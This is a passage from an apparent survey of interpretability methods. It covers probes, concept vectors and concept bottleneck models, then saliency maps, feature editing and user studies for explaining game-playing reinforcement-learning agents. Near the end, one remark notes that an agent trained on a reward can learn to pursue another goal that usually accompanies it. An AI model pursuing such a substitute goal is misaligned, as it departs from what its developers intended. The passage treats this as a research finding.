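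Marking pixels is expensive. A probe needs only one mark per example, and it can find a concept that is spread over many neurons. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the simplest kind. A researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network, records the activations h at one layer, and trains a small classifier on them while the network stays fixed. For a concept that is either present or absent, the classifier can be

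p(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then measures its accuracy on examples it has not seen. Alain and Bengio probed for the classes themselves and found that they became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next. Others have since probed for grammar, for chess concepts and for the truth of statements.

A probe also learns, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that only the probe could have learned. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The difference between the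 two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If one probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another gets 96% and 71%, the second is much better evidence about the network, despite being slightly less accurate. In the paper's experiments, linear probes were more selective than probes with several layers at similar accuracy on this kind of task.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control is not entirely fair. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the real task requires attention to context. In the control task, it always has the same category, so the best strategy is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common category for any new word. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore compares two rather different skills.

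### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

A probe can also succeed because the input gives the concept away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two limits. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

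U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of several studies of the same effect, a task for which the exact limits are known. Scores are R² values, the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. When the type of data changed, a probe's score for one important quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information to extract. The ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share U rose slightly, from (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 to (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82, although the raw scores alone suggest that the network had stopped representing the quantity properly.

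Some published claims about language models look weaker when probes are compared with baselines that use only the text. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama 2 represents where named places are. For places around the world, a baseline using only the letter combinations in the names scored 0.61, and the probes still scored well above it. For places in New York City, the baseline scored 0.33 and the published probe scores were 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that the model represents where places are within the city. Another group had trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations had been role-played to reveal these attributes, so these accuracies neither support nor refute the claim that the model represents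 its users.

Garg's reanalysis of a network that plays the board game Othello shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of labels. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the baseline of 0.80 obtained by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring later colour changes. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", a linear probe reached 0.99, against a baseline of 0.81. With only the first set of labels, they could easily have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. A failed probe, like a low score in network dissection, may mean that people looked for the wrong concept.

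Setting the limits also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which features count as simple. The ceiling is unknown for most of the language-model studies, so Garg set it to 1. Even a score far above the floor doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

### Readable but not used

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained language networks on tasks that either did or did not require a given grammatical property. Probes could detect the property about equally well in both cases. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing it from the activations of the language model BERT and measuring how BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing that property changed the predictions.

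The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple black shapes in an image. This type of network divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, and a summary list from which it computes the answer. They ran the network on two images that differed by one shape and copied the activations for a single patch from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the network must use something in those activations.

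In the middle layers, copying the activations for a shape that both images contained could change the count from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly from the patches showing that shape. In the final layers, probes read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect. By then the answer seems to have moved to the summary list. Probes could already read the count from that list in the middle layers, but copying the list changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. They needed the true counts to train and test the probes, but the copying experiment needs only the network's outputs and two images that differ in a known way.

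How much a model uses the information a probe can read from it varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on four language models, reports that directions from which a relation between concepts could be read had a fairly strong influence on the word predictions of two Llama models, but often only a weak influence on those of Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe down into features and separates those to which the model's output is also sensitive from those that matter only to the probe. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing an equal number of probe-only features.

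### Concept vectors

Kim and colleagues had already combined a probe with a test of influence in a method called TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate it with the question of whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output. A person collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets at one layer, and the direction v perpendicular to its dividing boundary is the concept vector. Then, for each zebra photograph x, they compute how fast the zebra score h changes as the activations f(x) move slightly in that direction:

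S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives a score of 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The labelling takes little work. For one test they took 30 pictures per concept from an image search, and found that arms mattered to a classifier's "dumbbell" output. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, so people can test for things its developers never labelled. "Female", for instance, was highly relevant to "apron".

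The researchers tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what a network relied on. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed how much it had depended on them. TCAV scores closely followed this measure. Fifty people were instead shown saliency maps from two of the networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They answered correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

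A concept vector captures whatever its examples have in common, which may not be what the person had in mind. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and pinstripes came first. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts twice, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal. The two vectors for a concept had an average similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although both usually separated the labelled examples well. Two vectors with the same name might therefore give different TCAV scores. TCAV also uses a gradient, so it can miss a concept when the output has already reached its ceiling, as happened with the capped sum.

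Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with doctors' knowledge for a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network's score for grade 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor could therefore recognise the sensitivity as a likely cause of the errors, and wanted to reduce it. Without the diagnoses and the medical criteria, nobody could have known whether the network had made a mistake or found a useful sign that doctors had overlooked.

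### Building the concepts into the network

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the question of whether a network uses a concept by making it predict the answer from concepts alone. One part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from that list. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the correct answer. If the network mistakes an artefact in a knee X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct this and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. On X-rays, with ten concepts, these networks were slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the best of them had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

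The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. Such a label describes the species and may be false for a particular photograph, for instance when the wings are out of view. It also lets a network predict black wings by recognising that the bird is a crow, without detecting the wings themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues found evidence that this could be easier. Simple classifiers had a median score of 2.3% for recognising the bird concepts and 65.9% for the species.

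High concept accuracy does not rule this out. Most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a network can be right about them most of the time without recognising much. This is why accuracy failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of bottleneck network more thoroughly. Five of them had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on the bird photographs. But in artificial images of birds with an attribute they do not normally have, the six networks detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. This suggests that they had memorised which concepts go with which species.

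Alshami and colleagues also used saliency maps to check whether each concept prediction depended on the right part of the picture. With GradCAM, 26% to 40% of the importance fell inside the region people had marked on the bird photographs. With Guided GradCAM, 53% to 68% did. However, Guided GradCAM's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. On photographs with smaller marked parts, the share was below 10% for every method Alshami and colleagues tried.

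A bottleneck can also pass on information beyond the named concepts. Many of these networks use a graded score, or several numbers, for each concept instead of a yes or no. On a dataset with only 40 concepts for 158 classes, such networks named the right class 71% to 75% of the time. Networks restricted to yes or no were right 9% to 10% of the time, and a classifier given the true concept labels was right about 12% of the time. Most of the higher accuracy must therefore come from information that the concept names don't describe. A person who reads the list of concepts would get a plausible but seriously incomplete explanation.

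People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to mark which concepts were present in a picture and to use an explanation to predict a network's output. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. Their predictions were right about 64% of the time, barely better than the 60% achieved by participants who saw only example pictures.

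### Letting another model supply the labels

The newer methods use other models to do most of the labelling. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, can score how well any phrase fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect uses these scores to find a phrase for the pictures that activate a unit most, and MILAN uses a captioning model to write a description. Neither is restricted to a fixed list of concepts like Broden's. In label-free concept bottleneck models, a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP's scores replace human labels in training. These models are called label-free because nobody labels anything new, but they still depend on concept labels, which CLIP produces. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP, which may miss what is in a particular picture.

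Checking a free-text description is harder than checking a name from a list, because there may be no labelled pictures of, for example, "wet fur seen from above". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make pictures from the description, then compares the unit's activations on these pictures and on ordinary photographs. The paper validates this method on output units, whose class is known. In one network, generated pictures of the correct class activated the unit more than an ordinary photograph did in 98% of comparisons, while those of random classes did so in 47%.

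This test favours descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a "pet" unit, because the generated pictures leave out everything else the unit responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both scores used in CoSy often failed to drop when they deleted half of the correct labels. They also compared scores on units whose concepts were known, mostly from the classes of the output layer. Correlation between activation and concept did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct description ranks above every wrong one. Looking only at the strongest activations scored 0.67. This comparison can't be repeated for units in the middle of a network, because their concepts aren't known.

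Using different models as judges can also give contradictory results. Alshami and colleagues compared two measures of whether a concept that a network discovered without labels has a single meaning. In the first, a vision-language model describes the image regions that activate the concept most, and the score depends on how varied the descriptions are. By this measure, nearly all the concepts mixed several meanings. The second groups the regions by visual similarity without using language, based on the activations of an image model called DINOv2. By this measure, most concepts had one meaning. They trust the second measure because its results agree with earlier studies in which people judged the same kinds of concepts.

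## Game-playing agents with no known best action (from 2017)

In the experiments described so far, photographs were labelled with classes and eye scans with diagnoses, so people could usually look up whether a network's output was right. Around 2017, researchers began to apply the same interpretability methods more widely to agents, which are systems that choose actions. Most of these agents played video games and had learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward. For most of these games, nobody has a list of the right actions.

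### Reward is not an answer key

A classifier's training data pairs each photograph with the class the network should output, whereas an agent receives a numerical reward. Suppose the agent moves left, and ten seconds later the score rises by 50. The reward doesn't show whether moving right would have earned 100, or which of the many actions in those ten seconds earned the 50. A Georgia Tech lecture describes reward as evaluative feedback, with "No supervision on the right action". In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) say that explanations of agents are harder to test than explanations of classifiers partly because agents lack labelled correct answers.

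To say which action is best, one has to count later rewards too. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state as the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. For the optimal policy, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which Ruml, in the lecture *Solving MDPs*, dates to Richard Bellman in 1957. One way to write it is

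Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability of each possible next state s′. The sum is over those states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q*.

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, which ends the game, or wait and take 2 points one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking the point now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should wait. Someone who looked only at the next reward would see 1 point against 0 and mark waiting as a mistake. The better action also depends on γ, which a person has to choose. With γ = 0.3, waiting is worth only 0.6, so the agent should take the point now.

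A state can also have more than one optimal action. If the immediate reward were 1.8 points, both actions would be optimal, and so would choosing between them at random. An answer key with one action per state would then count the other optimal action as wrong.

For a small game, a computer can find Q* by starting from a guess, applying the equation to every state and repeating until the numbers stop changing. This requires a list of all the states and the probabilities of moving between them. The method is easy to use for noughts and crosses, and people have built complete tables for chess endings with up to seven pieces. Tel Aviv University's *MDPs with a very large number of states* gives backgammon as an example of a game with too many states to list.

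Estimating the best move by simulation also takes a lot of computation. According to *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, work from the 1990s that appeared online in 2025, a typical backgammon decision has about 20 legal moves. Their expected values often differ by only about 0.01, so finding the best move takes at least 10,000 simulated games per move, or hundreds of thousands per decision. Even then, the simulations measure how good a move is when a particular program plays the rest of the game, and that program may not play optimally. Outside games, people often don't know the probabilities they would need for a simulation.

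### What is lost without the best action

One could object that interpretability doesn't require a known best action, because an explanation describes what the agent's network computes, whether or not the resulting action is good. Simonyan and colleagues could make a saliency map for a wrong classification as easily as for a right one. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests explanations without reference to the best action, by checking whether they predict what a policy will do.

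This objection seems right about running a method, and mostly right about testing whether an explanation is faithful. But without a known best action, people can't tell which decisions are errors. With labelled photographs, anyone can collect the ones a classifier gets wrong and examine their maps. A low score at the end of a game shows that something went wrong, but not which of several thousand actions caused it.

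An odd-looking explanation is also harder to judge when no one knows the best action. When a network for grading eye disease turned out to be sensitive to an unexpected type of aneurysm, a doctor could connect this with the network's known mistakes. If a game-playing agent ignores something that every human player watches, it may have a defect, or it may have learned that the thing doesn't matter.

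### Blurring the screen

This problem arose in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), one of the first thorough studies of saliency for agents. The agents played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each agent's network output a score for every action, which determined the policy, and an estimate of the current state's value.

Gradient maps of such agents were hard to read, so Greydanus and colleagues used a form of occlusion. They blurred a small region of the screen instead of covering it with a grey square, because a square adds edges and colours that weren't there before. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain without adding a new object. If u is the list of action scores for the original screen and u′ the list for the blurred one, the importance of the region is

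S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

If blurring changes the scores of two actions from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, the importance is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. They repeated this for points five pixels apart across the screen and made a second map the same way from the value estimate. Nobody needs to know a good action to make either map.

The formula can overstate a region's importance, because only the differences between the action scores affect the policy. If blurring raised the scores from 3 and 1 to 5 and 3, the agent would choose each action with the same probability as before, but the region would get an importance of 4.

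The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the saliency maps suggested that while the agent was lining up its shot, its action scores depended mainly on the position of its own paddle and hardly on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of actions that works because the ball and the opponent move the same way every time. They considered this evidence that the agent had overfitted to one opponent.

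Measured by the reward, however, the agent was playing almost perfectly. Its strategy is a flaw only if people want an agent that can also beat other opponents, which the reward does not measure. The map is also ambiguous, because the network had a memory of earlier frames and the blur affected only the current one. An agent that ignored the ball could therefore produce a similar map to one that had already worked out where the ball was going. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have been a more direct test.

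The maps were easier to interpret for agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pacman agents did not track the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the reward and find that being caught by a ghost earned 0 points. An agent for the racing game Enduro responded to the distant mountains instead of the car in front of it. People could make these diagnoses without knowing the optimal policy, but they had to know that ghosts and other cars are dangerous.

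### An agent that reads the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents for which they knew what it should find. They trained new agents to imitate a strong player in three games. For some agents, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the strong player's most probable action. The other agents saw random values in the same place, so they had to rely on the game itself. All the agents reached human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

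They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one with hint pixels and one without, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who thought the agent without hints had the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18, while the number who chose the other agent fell from 15 to 8. Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought the agent with hints mainly used the ball, and after seeing them, 21 said it used the hint pixels.

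This is good evidence that the maps can reveal such a shortcut, though 13 of the 31 students still didn't identify the more robust agent. No separate group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. The experiment was easier than most real cases. The shortcut was in a fixed strip of the screen where nothing else of interest happened, and the strong player's actions served as the correct answers during training. For the ordinary Pong agent, the researchers had no second agent with a known strategy to compare it with.

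### Moving the tunnel

Researchers who used saliency maps usually claimed more than that part of the screen mattered to the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the salient regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only 3 of the claims, and for one of these they only collected more maps from other runs of the game. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could disprove one of the claims, that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

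Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in three parts: which concept is salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. Researchers can use such a claim to predict what should happen when the game changes. Blurring is a poor way to test the claim, because it alters pixels without altering the game and can produce a screen the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which researchers can edit the game's state. They moved objects, let the game draw the new screen, and computed new saliency maps with three methods.

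Their best-known example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often make a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball hit many bricks from behind. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which could mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, shifting the wall sideways should shift the highlighted region too. In the experiment, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The agent may well aim at tunnels in the places where they usually form, but it doesn't seem to have learned a general idea of a tunnel.

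A second example comes from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the on-screen score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its progress along its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died earlier, so the score did matter, as the saliency map suggested. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as before, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (between 0.041 and 0.274), so the map gave almost no information about how the score affected the agent's play.

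Another hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player. This pattern was weak at best over 1,000 frames, although people who watch the saliency maps tend to notice it. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039 across the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it.

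These experiments depended on concept labels, but not on knowing the best action. Measuring how salient an enemy is requires knowing which pixels show an enemy, and ToyBox supplied the position of every object. A simulator can provide such labels with complete accuracy and no extra labelling work, because it drew the objects. A camera on a real car provides only pixels, which people or another model would have to label. Atrey and colleagues note that researchers without access to the game's state can edit the pixels by hand, but this is more tedious.

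*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most experiments with saliency maps for agents used Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the maps as still primarily an exploratory tool for agents. It also mentions a 2021 comparison with records of where human players look, in which the agents' maps became more like human gaze as the agents improved. However, similarity to human gaze would be a bad standard for an agent that plays better than people by looking elsewhere.

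### Coins, buzzsaws and clouds of colour

In 2020, researchers studied an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The only reward is for reaching the coin, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its estimated probability of completing the level. The agent failed about 1 level in 200.

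Feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a unit, produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond this network's first layer. The researchers tried changing the search, its target and the variety of the game's graphics, but nothing helped. They suspect that the network recognises objects by small, specific arrangements of pixels, which are reliable within the game but behave unpredictably in the other images the search passes through.

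Real screens from the game worked much better. The researchers ran a few thousand of them through the network, grouped the channels of one layer into a small number of directions, and looked at the patches that activated each direction most. Many directions had a recognisable subject, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. People named the directions by hand and weren't always sure of the names. They called one direction "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

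They then used integrated gradients to divide the value estimate among these directions, showing which objects raised or lowered it at each moment of play. To find possible errors without knowing the best actions, they looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's estimate implied. At one such moment, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. This method replaces part of what correct answers provide, since it finds moments when the agent's estimate conflicts with what happens next, but it would miss a poor action whose poor result the agent predicts correctly.

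The most convincing test was to edit the network. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of them points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With v = (1, 0), for instance, the activations (3, 4) become (0, 4). The researchers built this step into the weights of the next layer, which should make the agent blind to buzzsaws. They made a second agent blind to enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

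| Agent | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the type of failure it was expected to increase. Failures at enemies moving right also rose somewhat after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The overall pattern is strong evidence that the agent uses these directions for what their names suggest, since a wrongly named direction would have caused different failures. But the edited agent still avoided many more buzzsaws than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The test needed a record of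 which object ended each attempt, which the simulator also provided, but it did not need an optimal policy.

### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found features for recognisable objects in only one layer of the network, and only when the agent had trained on many game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few kinds of graphics and simple rules. This would explain why the network's features for objects were clear, while those for fine visual details and for the course of the game were not.

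To test the idea, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of the eight main features in each agent were interpretable.

| Training levels | New levels completed by the two agents | Features judged interpretable, lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% and 64% | 4% and 53% |
| 1,000 | 75% and 73% | 10% and 21% |
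| 10,000 | 98% and 97% | 54% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% and 99% | 70% and 96% |

The general trend is clear, but the ratings are very subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating when they thought the trend was clear. The group calls the hypothesis highly unproven.

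A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense, so background objects were not supposed to matter. But an agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised them, and recognising the background is a good way to tell how far away the end of a familiar level is. A method that correctly identified this use of the background would have received a low rating. The scores therefore partly measure whether the agent plays as a person would expect.

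### The outcome behind a value

Saliency maps and feature directions concern what an agent responds to on the current screen, but people often want to know what an action is supposed to lead to. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call this the intended outcome in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, defined as the future states whose rewards went into the agent's value for an action. They proved that one cannot, in general, recover the intended outcome after ordinary training.

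The proof uses a game with two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 points if it repeats the first and 1 point if it doesn't. Without discounting, the start and both first moves have a value of 2. One optimal policy goes up twice and another goes down twice, so nobody can tell from the value of the start which route the agent expects to take.

This is similar to the ties that make an answer key ambiguous, except that here even the agent's own numbers don't resolve the ambiguity. How widely the result applies is less clear, because someone who also knew the rules and all of the agent's other values could follow the best moves forward from any state and would get stuck only where two moves tie. Yau and colleagues conclude more broadly that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind. Their example supports this for methods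 that have access only to the values, but not for every method that examines a network's activations.

Watching the agent play isn't a complete substitute, because what it does now may differ from what it experienced in training. One of their blackjack agents had trained on a small, fixed set of past games and overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation of its play shows what happens when it draws a card, but not the mistaken expectation that made it stop early.

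Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. For each state and action, the agent keeps a second table H, which they call a belief map. It contains the number of times the agent can expect to reach each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever training updates the value of an action, it updates H in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

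Here α is the size of the update, 1₍s,a₎ adds one visit to the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. In the two-move game, the map for going up ends with one visit to the second move up, and the map for going down ends with one visit to the second move down. Multiplying each visit by its reward and adding the results gives the correct value of 2 in both cases, but the maps show different routes.

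Yau and colleagues proved that the maps and the values always agree in this way if the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, although the maps still looked sensible in the team's experiments. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two routes that were equally good.

The method needs neither correct answers nor labelled examples, but people have to understand the states. That is easy when a state is a hand of cards or a position on a small grid. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest keeping a map over concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned, and detecting them with concept vectors, which would require labelled examples.

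### How people test explanations of agents

Many recent tests ask people to predict something about an agent. In the simplest version, people get an explanation and predict the agent's next action. The correct answer is whatever the agent does, so researchers can always look it up. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two drawbacks. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one shows little about its overall strategy, and the explanation must not mention the next action. Asking about the agent's current sub-goal avoids both problems, but researchers may then have to choose suitable moments and label them by hand.

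Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's overall goal. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants saw four kinds of explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
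|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and graph of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think the maps can help only if people and the network agree on which features matter for a goal. The graph of expected rewards did well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, the only agent with negative rewards. Participants' confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right. Those who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were correct only 20.8% of the time. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so better instructions might have raised the scores somewhat.

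The goals in this study are correct answers of a sort, because the researchers chose the rewards. But an agent trained on a reward can learn to pursue something else that usually goes along with it. An explanation that revealed this other goal would lead people to an answer scored as wrong in the test.

Cheng and colleagues describe a common test that needs no participants. Researchers disturb the pixels or moments that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent earns much less reward. They don't need to know the highest possible reward. As with deleting pixels from a photograph, though, the agent may do badly just because the disturbance creates a situation it has never seen.

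Kim and colleagues (2026) test explanations of game-playing agents by changing the state of the game. They trained three policies for Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards: one for finding diamonds, one for hoarding items and one that discouraged attacks on monsters. A language model reads an explanation of one policy and writes five predictions of what the policy will do after specific changes to the game. The researchers make the changes, run the policy and count how many predictions come true. In 41 scenarios, the best existing method scored 0.20. Their own method, which tests the claims in a draft explanation against the policy before keeping them, scored 0.46. Without that step, the explanations scored 0.17 for faithfulness and 0.99 for fluency. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without testing it raised the faithfulness score only to 0.18.

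These results support the objection that one can explain an agent without knowing its best action. However, no people took part, and each explanation determines its own test, so one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test. The same study also gives good reason to think that a known right answer can make an explanation harder to evaluate, because someone who only knows the task can appear to understand a model that is usually right. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, more than any method that did have access. It could often predict the classifier's output from general knowledge of the subject. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score dropped, while that of their own method hardly changed.

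Some tests that don't rely on users' opinions still rely on human concepts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's behaviour into logical rules and measures how well the rules match what it does. The method can also measure how far two sets of rules differ, which may reveal that two agents with equal rewards use different strategies. But people must first define the terms used in the rules. *CausalXRL* (2026), which builds a causal model of an agent's decisions, also depends on experts to specify the representations, and according to its limitations section, suitable representations may not be available.

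Researchers can also break an agent on purpose and test whether an explanation helps people find the fault. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students looked for the event that made a simulated driver switch from one policy to another. Eight could ask for clips of particular situations, and five saw a fixed selection of important moments. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with the fixed selection made more correct first guesses, and that the interactive tool helped only once people used it to check their ideas. It also describes a 2021 study of a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. Showing people pictures of how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently raised the share who identified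 the flaw from 57% to 90%.

Rachum and colleagues propose to go one step further and measure whether an explanation helps to repair the agent. In their design, which has no results yet, a language model receives a broken agent and one explanation method, and it may use the method as often as it likes within a budget. One of the planned faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small rewards nearby, as in the example of 1 point now or 2 points later. The score is

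(repaired − broken) / (original − broken)

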